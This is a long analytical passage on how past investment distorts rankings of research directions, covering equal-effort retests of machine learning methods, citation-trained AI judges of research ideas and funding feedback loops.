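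Estimates from instruments can also be highly sensitive to a small number of observations. Young found this in a 2020 review of papers in the American Economic Association's journals, according to Ransom's lecture slides, *Causality without a valid identification strategy*. Research directions offer few suitable events, and an event that affects one direction may not show how another would respond to the same investment.

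The most direct remedy is to give both directions equal investment and compare the results. Experimenters then don't have to reconstruct why earlier researchers chose as they did, because they set the investment themselves. But they have to equalise the totals, including the tools each direction has inherited. If they gave A and B four more units each, A would score 1.2 and B 0.9, and A would still appear better, because B has to receive eight more units than A to match its total investment. The result also holds only at the level of investment tested, since one direction can do better at low investment and the other at high investment.

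### Failures and directions nobody tried

Remedies that rely on past research are also limited because researchers often don't publish their failures. Suppose two directions are equally good, and every attempt in either has a 5% chance of producing a publishable result. If researchers make 100 attempts in one direction and 10 in the other, they will publish an average of five successes in the first and half a success in the second. The smaller direction has a 60% chance of producing no publications. A reader who knew the number of attempts could calculate that the success rates were similar, but the record omits the unpublished attempts.

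Directions that nobody has tried have no results. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many they catch again. *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture-recapture models* points out that the data can't determine the population's size if some animals have no chance of being caught. The same is true if every animal has at least some minimum chance but the chances vary in an unknown way. An ecologist can get an answer by assuming a family of distributions for those chances, but another family may fit the data equally well and give a different answer. Likewise, any estimate of how many good directions researchers have missed depends heavily on assumptions about how they choose what to try.

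Mabrok raises this problem for AI systems that learn from the scientific literature, which leaves out frameworks that nobody has thought of. But he also argues that the literature preserves abandoned alternatives, such as the geometric algebra that William Clifford developed in the nineteenth century, as well as unsolved problems and anomalous results that may indicate where the dominant approach is weak. Old papers are therefore a good source of candidates to test, but their results also reflect unequal investment, so they are a poor basis for ranking those candidates.

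### When the confusion is harmless

Many decisions don't require estimating merit separately from investment. The record is the right guide for predicting next year's results if investment will stay the same, and for choosing a method that has to work today. In the worked example, A will again score 1.0 and B 0.7, so a forecaster who removed the effect of investment and predicted that B would win would be wrong.

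The record can also rank directions correctly when their merits differ enough. A's eight extra units add 0.4 to its result, so B would still lead in the record if its merit were above 0.9. And if researchers have mostly invested in the better directions, the record exaggerates the differences in merit but keeps the directions in the right order.

Confusing merit with investment does harm when a funder uses the research record to decide where to invest. The funder needs to know how a research direction would do with more investment, which may be very different from how it will do if nothing changes. A model that accurately predicts next year's results may therefore still be a poor guide to what to fund, and testing its forecasts under the usual pattern of investment would not reveal the problem.

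## What equal effort does to the ranking of methods

Experimenters can only partly equalise the effort put into two methods, because they can't give a neglected method software that other people have spent twenty years writing. They equalise what they can control, usually the search for good settings, the training recipe or the amount of computation. Several groups have done this for machine learning methods that the field had already ranked.

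Published rankings can be biased in favour of old methods or new ones. Established methods have better software and chips. But researchers who propose a new method often spend months tuning it and much less time tuning the baseline, the older method they compare it with. Most equal-effort studies correct for weak baselines, because extra tuning takes far fewer resources than building a new library or chip.

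### Recurrent networks with the same tuning

By 2016 several newer designs had better published scores than the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent design from 1997. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) compared the LSTM with two of them, the recurrent highway network (RHN) and NAS, a design that an automated search had picked from thousands of candidates.

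They gave all three designs the same number of weights and used the same program to search for good settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. The search ran until the results seemed to stop improving, which took about 1,500 trials for one version of the LSTM. The table gives each design's perplexity on a standard collection of English text. A perplexity of 60 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words, so lower is better.

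| | Earlier published score | Score after equal tuning (24 million weights) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million weights) | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 (24 million weights) | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 (25 million weights) | 59.7 |

The LSTM moved from last place to first, improving by almost 11 points while its rivals improved by 3 to 4. Melis and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the RHN's inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly, which is hard to avoid while developing a model.

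The LSTM's lead over NAS is less secure than it looks in the table. Melis and colleagues tried the LSTM with one, two and four layers but NAS with only one, and the one-layer LSTM scored 59.5, practically the same as NAS. On a second collection of text the LSTM led more clearly, with 65.9 against 69.8 for NAS and 75.6 for the RHN. On a third, where the models predicted single characters, all three were nearly level.

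### Convolutional networks with modern recipes

ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2015, scored about 76% on ImageNet with the training recipes of its time. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) trained the same network with newer optimisers and ways of altering the training images, and it reached 80.4%. Their recipe also used more computation, which may account for some of the gain. Researchers often use ResNet-50 as the baseline for new designs, so a design that beat the old score by three points may have owed its whole lead to a better training recipe.

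The main rival of convolutional networks is the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and applies attention to them. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) compared six vision transformers with seven ResNets, all trained on the same collection of about 300 million images. The transformers needed a quarter to a half as much computation as the ResNets to reach the same average performance over five test sets. Many researchers concluded that convolutional networks could not compete at large scale.

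Two later projects challenged this conclusion. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) presented ConvNeXt, a purely convolutional network that performed about as well as a leading family of vision transformers. Most of its design choices were already known, but nobody had combined them. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues trained convolutional networks called NFNets on far more images, using between 400 and 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU chips. The NFNets matched the published results of vision transformers with similar compute budgets, and the best scored 90.4% on ImageNet.

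These results reduced the transformers' lead to roughly zero, but they don't show that convolution is better. ConvNeXt and the NFNets are improved designs, so their results show what convolutional networks can do after more investment, not how well the 2015 ResNets would have done. Smith and colleagues also compared their networks with published scores for vision transformers, which might have improved with further tuning.

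### Equal settings are not equal effort

Researchers have proposed many changes to the transformer, but few have caught on. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of them in one codebase and compared each with an ordinary transformer of 223 million weights, keeping either the number of weights or the number of operations roughly equal where they could. Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement.

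Most of the changes that did help were small, made the model bigger or slower, or came from the codebase that Narang and colleagues used for the tests. Ordinary programming errors probably don't explain the failures. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new versions, and all six who replied said their method had been implemented correctly. But a method may depend on details of the software in which its inventors developed it.

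Narang and colleagues deliberately used nearly the same training settings for every model, because they wanted to find changes that work without retuning. This is a sensible test for an engineer who wants a quick improvement, but it puts changes at a disadvantage when judging their merit, because researchers had already found settings that suited the ordinary transformer. A change that needs a different learning rate is unlikely to perform as well as it could.

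Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*, trained 19 more recent modifications at 1.2 billion weights, each on about 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The ordinary transformer averaged 48.3% on twelve tests, and the best modification averaged 49.2%. Only two improvements remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, and five modifications were significantly worse. When they trained one of the two successful designs at 3 billion weights, training broke down in all three attempts. Like the earlier study, this one did not tune any modification separately, so different training settings might have prevented the breakdowns.

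### Optimisers and their baselines

Research on optimisers shows how much tuning each method separately can matter. Language models are usually trained with AdamW, which adjusts each weight individually, unlike Muon and Shampoo. Earlier papers had claimed that alternatives to AdamW could train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such alternatives.

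Wen and colleagues first examined an AdamW recipe that several of those papers had used as their baseline. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights, enough to account for most of the claimed gains. They then tuned every optimiser separately on models with up to about 500 million weights. They varied one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly lowered the loss, and continued until no change helped.

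An optimiser's speedup here is the amount of text AdamW would need to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the optimiser used. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. Muon and a related optimiser, Soap, were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion weights. At that size, Muon still reached a lower loss than AdamW but no longer did better on other tests, averaging 67.0% to AdamW's 67.2%.

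The researchers' hardware may also have affected the ranking. In a similar study by Semenov and colleagues, two other optimisers, AdEMAMix and Mars, beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each change to its weights. AdEMAMix and Mars reduce random variation between batches, which helps most when batches are small. Wen and colleagues had 128 TPU chips, which need large batches to run efficiently, while Semenov and colleagues apparently used one to eight GPUs, for which small batches may be better.

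Careful tuning can also restore an advantage. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) derived rules for how each optimiser's settings should change as a model grows. With these rules, Muon, Soap and Shampoo remained about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. Their advantage quickly disappeared as the models grew if the settings were changed by the wrong rules.

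Small errors in tuning matter so much because loss falls very slowly with computation. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is computation, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a change of about 2%/0.05 = 40% in computation. A slightly wrong learning rate can therefore hide a real speedup of 1.4 or create a false one. A full search for every optimiser at 1.2 billion weights would have taken too much computation, so Wen and colleagues predicted the best settings from smaller models. They checked the prediction for AdamW with a full search, but Muon's settings may have been further from the best. It is still disputed whether Muon's speedup at this size is 1.1 or 1.4.

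Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, found a similar pattern for an addition to Muon that changes how strongly training shrinks the weights at each step. With the same settings for both versions, the addition seemed to save a third of the computation, a speedup of 1.52 times. After Xin tuned each version separately, the speedup fell to 1.03 times. The share of the advantage that survived tuning grew from about 10% to 21% as the models became eight times as large. But the largest model had only 15 million active weights, and Xin trained the larger models once per setting, so this growth is weak evidence about models of practical size.

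### Advantages that grow with scale

An equal budget can also mislead if it is too small. The invented figures below give the error rates (in percent) of two methods at three budgets.

| Budget | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method P | 40 | 32 | 25.6 |
| Method Q | 50 | 35 | 24.5 |

P's errors fall by 20% with each tenfold increase in the budget, and Q's fall by 30%. An experimenter who tests both methods only at a budget of 1 sees a clear win for P but learns nothing about how either one improves. Measuring each method's rate of improvement takes at least two budgets, and checking whether that rate stays constant takes at least three, preferably with both methods retuned at each.

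Real architectures can change rank in this way. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained ten designs at different sizes and found that the best one could vary with scale.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured the slopes of two important designs, the LSTM and the transformer. They based their LSTM on the recipe of Melis and colleagues and searched for good learning rates for both designs. Where C is the number of operations in training, they found

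transformer loss = 1.9 + 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

LSTM loss = 1.9 + 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

The constant 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The transformer's loss falls faster with computation because its exponent is larger. To match an LSTM trained with C operations, a transformer needs operations proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or about C^0.72. The ratio of the LSTM's computation to the transformer's is therefore proportional to C^0.28, which nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in C. At a loss 3.4 above the minimum, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer. At 2.5 above the minimum, which takes an LSTM about a hundred times as much computation to reach as 3.4, it needed 29 times as much as the transformer.

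A small test would therefore have badly understated the transformer's advantage, but it would still have ranked the transformer first, because the transformer led at every scale measured. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method could also do worse than its rivals at small scale and better at large scale. Researchers with small budgets would probably reject such a method. By contrast, most of the other improvements to transformers that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave about the same advantage at every scale.

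The size of the advantage at modern budgets is much less certain. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the improvements they counted made training 3,360 times as efficient at 2023 budgets, mostly because of the move from LSTMs to transformers. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the estimate would be 485 or 35,860. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers had spent years learning how to scale transformers. The study equalised computation and the search for learning rates but could not correct for that earlier work, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that similar work on LSTMs might reduce the gap.

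### Three ways to equalise cost

Experimenters also have to decide what "equal" means. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) compares common measures of efficiency, including the number of weights, operations (FLOPs) and speed, and finds that two models can rank in the opposite order under different measures. Researchers can therefore make a model look efficient, perhaps without realising it, by reporting only the measure that favours it.

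Weight counts and operation counts can rank models differently. The Universal Transformer, which Narang and colleagues tested, applies the same layer repeatedly, so it had far fewer weights than the ordinary transformer but needed about four times as many operations. The number of operations is also a poor guide to running time. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) notes that it leaves out memory access, communication between chips and how fully the chips are used. *The Framework Tax* (2023) adds that operations differ in how well a chip can run them in parallel.

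Operation counts and chip time both leave out the work of the people who write and tune the program. In the invented example below, A is an established method, B is easy to set up but runs slowly on current chips, and C runs fast but is hard to tune. The first two columns give the methods' scores after thorough tuning. The last column gives their scores when each team has 100 working hours and as many chips as it needs.

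| | Equal operations | Equal time on the chip | Equal researcher hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Method B | 66 | 55 | 58 |
| Method C | 63 | 63 | 54 |

B ranks first at equal operations, C at equal time and A at equal researcher hours. Equal operations is the most useful comparison for deciding whether to build a chip better suited to B. Equal time is more useful to a company that has to use the chips it owns. Equal researcher hours matter to a student choosing a thesis topic, but they are the worst guide to a method's merit, because A's team starts with everything that earlier teams learned.

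The studies in this section measured effort in different ways. Melis and colleagues equalised the number of weights, Gundlach and colleagues counted operations, and Smith and colleagues compared chip time. None of them equalised researcher hours. Automated search for settings is a partial substitute because it applies the same procedure to every method, but someone still has to choose which settings to search.

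### Sparse autoencoders and simple baselines

Research on AI safety has had its own dispute over baselines. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which people can't read directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

activations ≈ f_1·d_1 + f_2·d_2 + … + f_n·d_n

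Here the d's are the patterns, and nearly all of the strengths f_1 to f_n are zero for any piece of text. Researchers hope that each pattern stands for a concept people can understand, such as a place or a tone of voice. They could then inspect a model's concepts, or strengthen one to steer what the model writes.

Researchers put a lot of effort into sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind's interpretability team named scaling them to larger models as one of its two main goals, and in 2024 the company released Gemma Scope, an open collection of trained autoencoders. Other groups developed many variants and applied them to leading commercial models. Soon a newcomer could download the tools and start experimenting within a day.

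*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering, found that even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders. In the same year, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well programs recognised harmful requests unlike those they had learned from. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. Because of this and other work, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

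*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested probes on many datasets. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) sometimes won on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. In a forum post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say that promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline. They write that they "really wanted SAEs to win", so bias against the method is unlikely to explain the findings.

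But a probe learns from examples that people have labelled for the task, while an autoencoder finds its patterns without labels, and a researcher must then work out which pattern matches the concept. In *Steering LLMs?*, which they call a partial rebuttal, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that *AxBench* underestimated autoencoders. When they used labelled examples to choose and name the patterns, the autoencoders came close to the benchmark's reference result for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights. This suggests that much of the gap in steering came from how researchers selected the patterns.

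Other recent evidence is less favourable. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data whose true patterns they knew, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those patterns. The method therefore remains disputed in 2026. It can steer models reasonably well with supervision, but there is still little evidence that it finds most of a model's real concepts, or that it beats a good probe when labels are available. Probes can't replace it for discovering concepts that nobody has thought to label, but discovery is harder to score.

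Investment made sparse autoencoders easy to study before anyone had shown that they were useful for these tasks. One of the method's largest supporters changed its priorities after the tests, however, so this isn't a case of lasting lock-in. The comparisons were also easy to run, because a linear probe takes very little time to train.

### How often the ranking changed

Giving each method its own tuning or recipe most often narrowed the gap between methods. Only the comparison between LSTMs and other recurrent networks clearly reversed a published ranking, and it did so for words but not for single characters. Convolutional networks matched vision transformers. Muon kept a smaller lead over AdamW, and the addition to Muon kept only a small part of its apparent gain. The transformer stayed ahead of the LSTM at every budget tested. For sparse autoencoders, stronger baselines removed the apparent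 advantage in probing, and better selection of patterns later closed much of the gap in steering.

These cases are not a random sample, because researchers tend to retune an old method when they already suspect that its published score is too low. If it still loses after months of work, they have little to publish. So reversals are probably less common among all published rankings than among published retests.

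The sample also leaves out the most neglected methods. LSTMs, ResNets and AdamW were all popular and had mature code, and they run mostly on the same fast matrix operations as their rivals. An experimenter could update them with a new recipe and some computing time. A method with no fast kernels and no established settings would need years of work before anyone could run a similar test, so we can't tell from these studies how often such a method would win.

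## AI models trained to judge research from citations and results

Equal-effort comparisons can take months, so researchers have made them for only a few methods. AI models can compare ideas much faster, and several groups have trained models to do this. But most training data comes from the ordinary research record, where an idea's merit is hard to separate from past investment in it. How much a model's judgments reflect past investment rather than merit depends on whether it learns to predict citations, experimental results or the preferences of individual researchers.

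### Learning to predict citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose research ideas with the potential for long-term impact. They measure a paper's impact by its expected number of citations over all future years. They trained one language model, Scientific Judge, to predict which of two papers has more citations, and then used it to train another, Scientific Thinker, to propose ideas.

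The training data came from 2.1 million papers posted on the preprint server arXiv by the end of 2024. Older papers have had more time to collect citations, and work in large fields has more researchers who might cite it, so Tong and colleagues paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date. They kept a pair only if the citation gap was at least eight and at least 30% of the higher count. They would drop a pair with 100 and 80 citations, for example, because the gap is only 20% of the higher count. The filter left 720,341 pairs, of which 83% were in physics and about 10% in computer science.

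For each pair of papers, the model reads both titles, abstracts and dates, then writes eight answers, each giving its reasoning and naming one paper. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it names the more cited paper and 0 otherwise, and training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns almost nothing from that pair. The reward depends only on citation counts, so the model can use any clue that predicts them, including the merit of an idea or the popularity of its tools.

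The main test used 1,000 pairs of papers that were not in the training data. The gaps were wider in this test, with the papers in each pair differing by at least 32 citations and by at least half the more-cited paper's count. The model judged each pair in both orders and had to be right both times, so random guessing would score only 25%. The table shows the results in percent for the best judge and for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking. Tong and colleagues built the judge on Qwen3, an open model with 30 billion weights.

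| | Computer science | Mathematics | Physics | Other fields | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 before training | 73.4 | 79.9 | 64.4 | 63.9 | 69.7 |
| Scientific Judge | 83.5 | 89.7 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87.5 | 84.8 | 77.4 | 78.4 | 81.6 |

The overall lead over GPT-5.4 is only 11 pairs in 1,000, which could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 did better in computer science, even though Tong and colleagues had not trained it for the task. General-purpose models can therefore already predict which AI papers will be popular, and this ability may influence their advice when a researcher asks which project to pursue.

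A language model may have read about the success of older papers before this training, so Tong and colleagues also tested the judge on 904 pairs of papers from 2025. It scored 83.1%, compared with 71.7% for the untrained model. On pairs from September to December 2025, after the untrained model was released, training raised the score from 69.6% to 81.4%, so the judge's accuracy doesn't come only from having read which papers became famous.

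The model's training also carried over to other fields and measures. A version trained only on computer science improved in mathematics, physics and the other fields too. The full version picked the better-reviewed of two papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, 88.5% of the time, up from 76.8% before training. These were easy cases, because the papers came from the top and bottom tenth of each year's ratings. Still, the result suggests that reviewers and citing authors reward many of the same things.

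### What the controls leave out

A judge of this kind might learn to recognise the style of famous laboratories or the names of fashionable topics. To check for this, Tong and colleagues ran two tests. One used 541 pairs of papers from the same quarter and subfield, with the same computer science professor linked to both papers. The other used 245 pairs on similar topics, which they found by using a program to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers and keeping pairs whose lists were sufficiently alike. In both tests, training improved the two Qwen3 models they checked by 8 to 12 percentage points.

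These controls remove part of the confounding. One professor's papers were probably produced with similar money, students and computers, so a difference in their citations is less likely to reflect the laboratory's wealth. But the controls do not account for how much other people have invested in each paper's research direction. Suppose a professor posts two papers in the same month, one with a small change to attention and the other with a new operation that has no fast kernel. Thousands of researchers can try the first by editing code they already have, while the second may take each of them weeks of programming. The first will probably collect more citations even if the second idea is better at equal effort, and training will reward the judge for choosing the first.

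Matching by topic doesn't solve this either, because two papers on the same topic can depend on very different tools. A stricter test would compare papers whose methods had similar software support, ran about equally well on current chips and built on a similar amount of earlier work. If the judge's advantage shrank on such pairs, the size of the drop would indicate how much of its accuracy came from recognising past investment.

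The judge's written reasoning suggests that investment matters to its predictions. One sample answer includes the heading "Citation Momentum". In another, the judge compared a tool for extracting information from documents with Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models, and correctly chose Gemini partly because of its "brand power". It also chose Open3D, a software library for three-dimensional data, over a new neural network, reasoning that researchers cite a widely used library whenever they use it. It correctly predicted that a paper on reinforcement learning for language models would be cited more than one combining neural networks with formal logic, which it described as rigorous but specialised.

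Tong and colleagues selected these examples, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its answer. All four answers were correct, so the reasoning is suitable for predicting citations, but it would be much less useful for deciding whether combining neural networks with logic deserved more investment.

*TastyBench*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong by Parv Mahajan and two co-authors, describes a narrower test of citation prediction. They took 38 papers from early 2024, all on using reinforcement learning to improve language models at mathematics, coding and reasoning, and ranked them by how quickly they gained citations. They then gave several models short descriptions of each method with the results removed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all predicted the ranking badly, whether asked which project to pursue or which would be cited faster.

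The tasks differ, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Scientific Judge's 83%. Papers in one subfield can still cover quite different topics, and an abstract usually mentions how well the method worked. Removing both clues leaves mostly the method itself, which seems to be a weak guide to citations. However, the sample was small, the models hadn't been trained for this task and are now about a year old, and nobody measured how well human experts would do. Mahajan and his co-authors also warn that citation speed may partly measure access to computing or the authors' prestige, and that their sample contains only published papers whose experiments succeeded.

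### Ideas that win tournaments

Scientific Thinker is a model trained to propose follow-up ideas to existing papers. During training, it reads a paper's title and abstract and writes eight proposals, each with a new title and abstract. A small version of Scientific Judge compares every pair of proposals, and each proposal's reward is the fraction of its seven comparisons that it wins. Training makes the model more likely to write proposals like those with high rewards.

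Tong and colleagues used 4,000 highly cited papers from 2025 as starting points. The generator's training therefore left out papers that few people had noticed, and a research direction was unlikely to be included unless it was already popular.

Tong and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro which of two proposals would be cited more, and took a majority vote. The larger version of Scientific Thinker beat the same model without this training in 81.5% of comparisons, and in 83.0% when the starting papers came from later months. A generator trained with a language model judge that had not been taught to predict citations won in 73.0% and 70.5% of comparisons, respectively. Teaching the judge to predict citations therefore helped, but most of the improvement over an even 50% came without it.

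Nobody carried out the proposals, but their abstracts describe experiments as if they had taken place, because the instructions asked the model to write as if for a typical academic paper. For example, Scientific Thinker proposed a bonus that rewards a language model for trying unusual solutions during training, and the abstract reports gains on mathematics, code and scientific problems that no one had measured. A vote on such an abstract can show that the idea resembles successful papers, but not that it works.

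The same example shows how existing tools can affect the vote, since how easy an idea is to adopt depends partly on what earlier researchers happened to build. The rival proposal, which came from the model before training, would have changed an earlier stage of the language model's training. GLM-5 chose the bonus on the grounds that it was easier to add to current systems and that researchers adopt and cite such changes faster. GPT-5.2 gave much the same reason.

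Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers receive few citations at first, that their controls cannot remove every bias and that the judge learned mainly from titles and abstracts. They also say that the evaluation may not reflect the true potential of untested ideas. They suggest that a fuller scientific taste would include judging whether an experiment is feasible and recognising distinctive and diverse ideas. Diversity is especially relevant here because a proposal gets no credit in the tournament for differing from the others.

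### Learning from experiments and personal preferences

A model can learn from experimental outcomes instead of citations. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to predict which of two ideas will score better on a set of benchmarks. Benchmark scores don't depend on how many people later read a paper or how famous its authors become, so using them removes the part of the confounding that comes from popularity after publication.

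But the scores still depend on how much effort went into each method. A model trained on the results published by 2016, for example, would have learned the ranking of recurrent networks that Melis and colleagues later reversed by tuning the networks equally. Since new methods often get more tuning than their baselines, a model might also learn that the newest idea tends to win. A model trained on citations would more often learn to favour ideas from popular directions. Neither kind of record includes many failures. Better training data would compare methods at equal effort and include the comparisons in which the new idea lost.

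Models can also learn from ratings of ideas that nobody has yet tried. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 AI-written proposals for 400 research requests and had two doctoral students and three language models score all of them. For each rater, Gu and colleagues trained a model to predict that rater's scores, and used it to train a small idea generator with eight billion weights.

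Each student then compared 30 proposals from their own generator with 30 from GPT-4.1, without knowing which were which. One student preferred their own generator's proposals in 19 cases and the other in 17, or 36 out of 60. If the students had no real preference, a total at least that high would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so this is only modest evidence that the method suits human tastes.

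No one has carried out these ideas, so investment can't have directly affected their ratings through later citations, extra tuning or fast code. But the raters learned what a good idea looks like from a field that past investment has shaped, and they may sensibly mark down a proposal that would be hard to carry out. Gu and colleagues also build this preference into training, where a separate model deducts points from proposals that seem difficult to execute or evaluate. An idea that needs a new kernel or chip could lose points, even if it would be excellent once someone built the tools.

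The two students agreed quite closely. The model trained on the first student's ratings correctly predicted that student's preferences for 76.6% of pairs, and the model trained on the second student's ratings did so for 74.7%. This agreement can't show whether both students recognised merit or had learned the same habits.

More experienced raters have the same limitation, although they may know better which obstacles are temporary. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a benchmark from 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements in which the researchers reported strong confidence. They estimate that a human researcher agrees with these judgements 77% of the time, whereas Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed 60%. Models therefore seem to have more trouble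 matching experts' opinions of untested proposals than predicting large differences in citations, though the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

### Three rounds of retraining

A biased judge does harm mainly when funders and researchers use its predictions to choose projects. The directions it rates highly then receive more effort, which improves their results and attracts citations. When developers train the next judge on this new record, the training data includes the effects of the first judge's predictions.

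Whether this loop strengthens an early lead depends largely on how people use the predictions. In the invented example below, each direction's result is its merit multiplied by the square root of the investment it has received, so returns diminish. Direction A has a merit of 1 and has received 16 units of investment, so its result is 4.0. Direction B has a merit of 1.2 and has received 4 units, so its result is 2.4. In each round, a funder has 20 new units to spend and can train a new judge on the latest results.

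| Rule for the new units | Start (A / B) | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the direction with the better result | 4.0 / 2.4 | 6.0 / 2.4 | 7.5 / 2.4 | 8.7 / 2.4 |
| In proportion to the results | 4.0 / 2.4 | 5.3 / 4.1 | 6.3 / 5.4 | 7.1 / 6.5 |
| Equal totals in round 1, then all to the better result | 4.0 / 2.4 | 4.5 / 5.4 | 4.5 / 7.6 | 4.5 / 9.3 |

Under the first rule, A's lead grows from 1.6 to 6.3. The judge predicts every round correctly, but B would have done better with the same investment.

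Dividing the units in proportion to the results has the opposite effect. A starts with 80% of all past investment, but because of diminishing returns it produces only 62.5% of the combined results, so it receives a smaller share of the new units than it has of the old ones. After three rounds, A's share of all investment has fallen to 63%, and B has nearly caught up. In general, the loop increases A's share of investment only if A's share of the new units is larger than its existing share.

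The third rule puts 16 of the first 20 units into B, which brings each direction's total to 20. After that round the best available result is 5.4, compared with 6.0 under the first rule, but by the end of the third round it is 9.3 instead of 8.7. If A had been the better direction, testing B would have wasted most of those 16 units, and the first rule would have been right from the start.

Scientific Thinker's training is closer to the first rule than to the second, because it repeatedly reinforces whichever proposals win more contests than average. People need not follow that rule so strictly. A funder could use the judge to draw up a long list and then choose from it at random, or use it only to remove hopeless proposals. The loop would also be weaker if researchers ignored the AI's advice, or if citations arrived so slowly that other events changed the field first.

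None of these studies follows the loop through one full round. Tong and colleagues trained a judge on past papers and a generator on the judge's choices, but they did not measure whether researchers who used these models changed direction, or how a judge trained on the resulting papers behaved. A direct test could give the judge's rankings to a random half of a group of laboratories and compare how concentrated each half's projects became. Researchers would also have to put enough effort into some of the rejected ideas to see how they would have done.

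### AI as an amplifier and as a way out

Mabrok argues both sides of the question. On the pessimistic side, AI systems learn from the literature of the dominant approach, so their proposals will tend to stay close to it. Mabrok calls this the bootstrap paradox. AI can also strengthen lock-in without making any mistakes of judgement. If it helps scientists run today's fluid simulations faster or find drugs with existing molecular models, the established methods become more productive and harder to leave. Mabrok says, without giving a count, that the overwhelming majority of current work on AI for science is of this kind.

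Human researchers already follow citations and fashions, but they make partly different mistakes, and this accidental variety sometimes keeps an unpopular direction alive. If thousands of them consult the same AI model, they may all neglect the same idea, which would remove some of that variety.

Mabrok nevertheless argues that the paradox is not fatal, partly because an AI system could search old papers for abandoned methods that suit today's problems, far more thoroughly than a person could. The work of Haithem Taha, an engineer who spent years studying the history of mechanics, is a model for such a search. The standard theory of wing lift depends on a sharp trailing edge. Taha returned to a nineteenth-century principle about how constrained bodies move and derived a theory that, according to Mabrok, also covers wings without one. The necessary mathematics was already available to the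 pioneers of flight.

Mabrok also argues that AI inherits the content of science but not the forces that keep scientists in established lines of research. A language model has no career to protect and no years of training in one method to give up. It can also manipulate mathematical structures without the interpretations that guide a human specialist. As early evidence, Mabrok cites conjectures that mathematicians found with the help of machine learning in 2021. More speculatively, Mabrok suggests asking AI systems to develop physics from a different starting point, such as Leibniz's idea that space consists only of relations between objects.

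The argument about careers is much weaker for a model trained on citations. Such a model has no career, but it is trained to predict the choices of people who do. If reviewers and students avoid a method because it is out of fashion, a good citation predictor has to learn to avoid it too. A general language model may be less constrained by fashion if explicitly asked to look for neglected methods, but this needs testing.

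Predicting impact can be useful to people who have to work within the field as it is, whatever causes the impact. A reader with little time may want the paper that others will build on, and a company choosing a software library benefits from its popularity because many users will find its faults. Tong and colleagues define taste as the ability to recognise and propose work with impact, so by their own standard the judge is right to count advantages that raise a paper's impact. These are not good reasons for a funder to rely on predicted impact when deciding whether to invest in a neglected direction.

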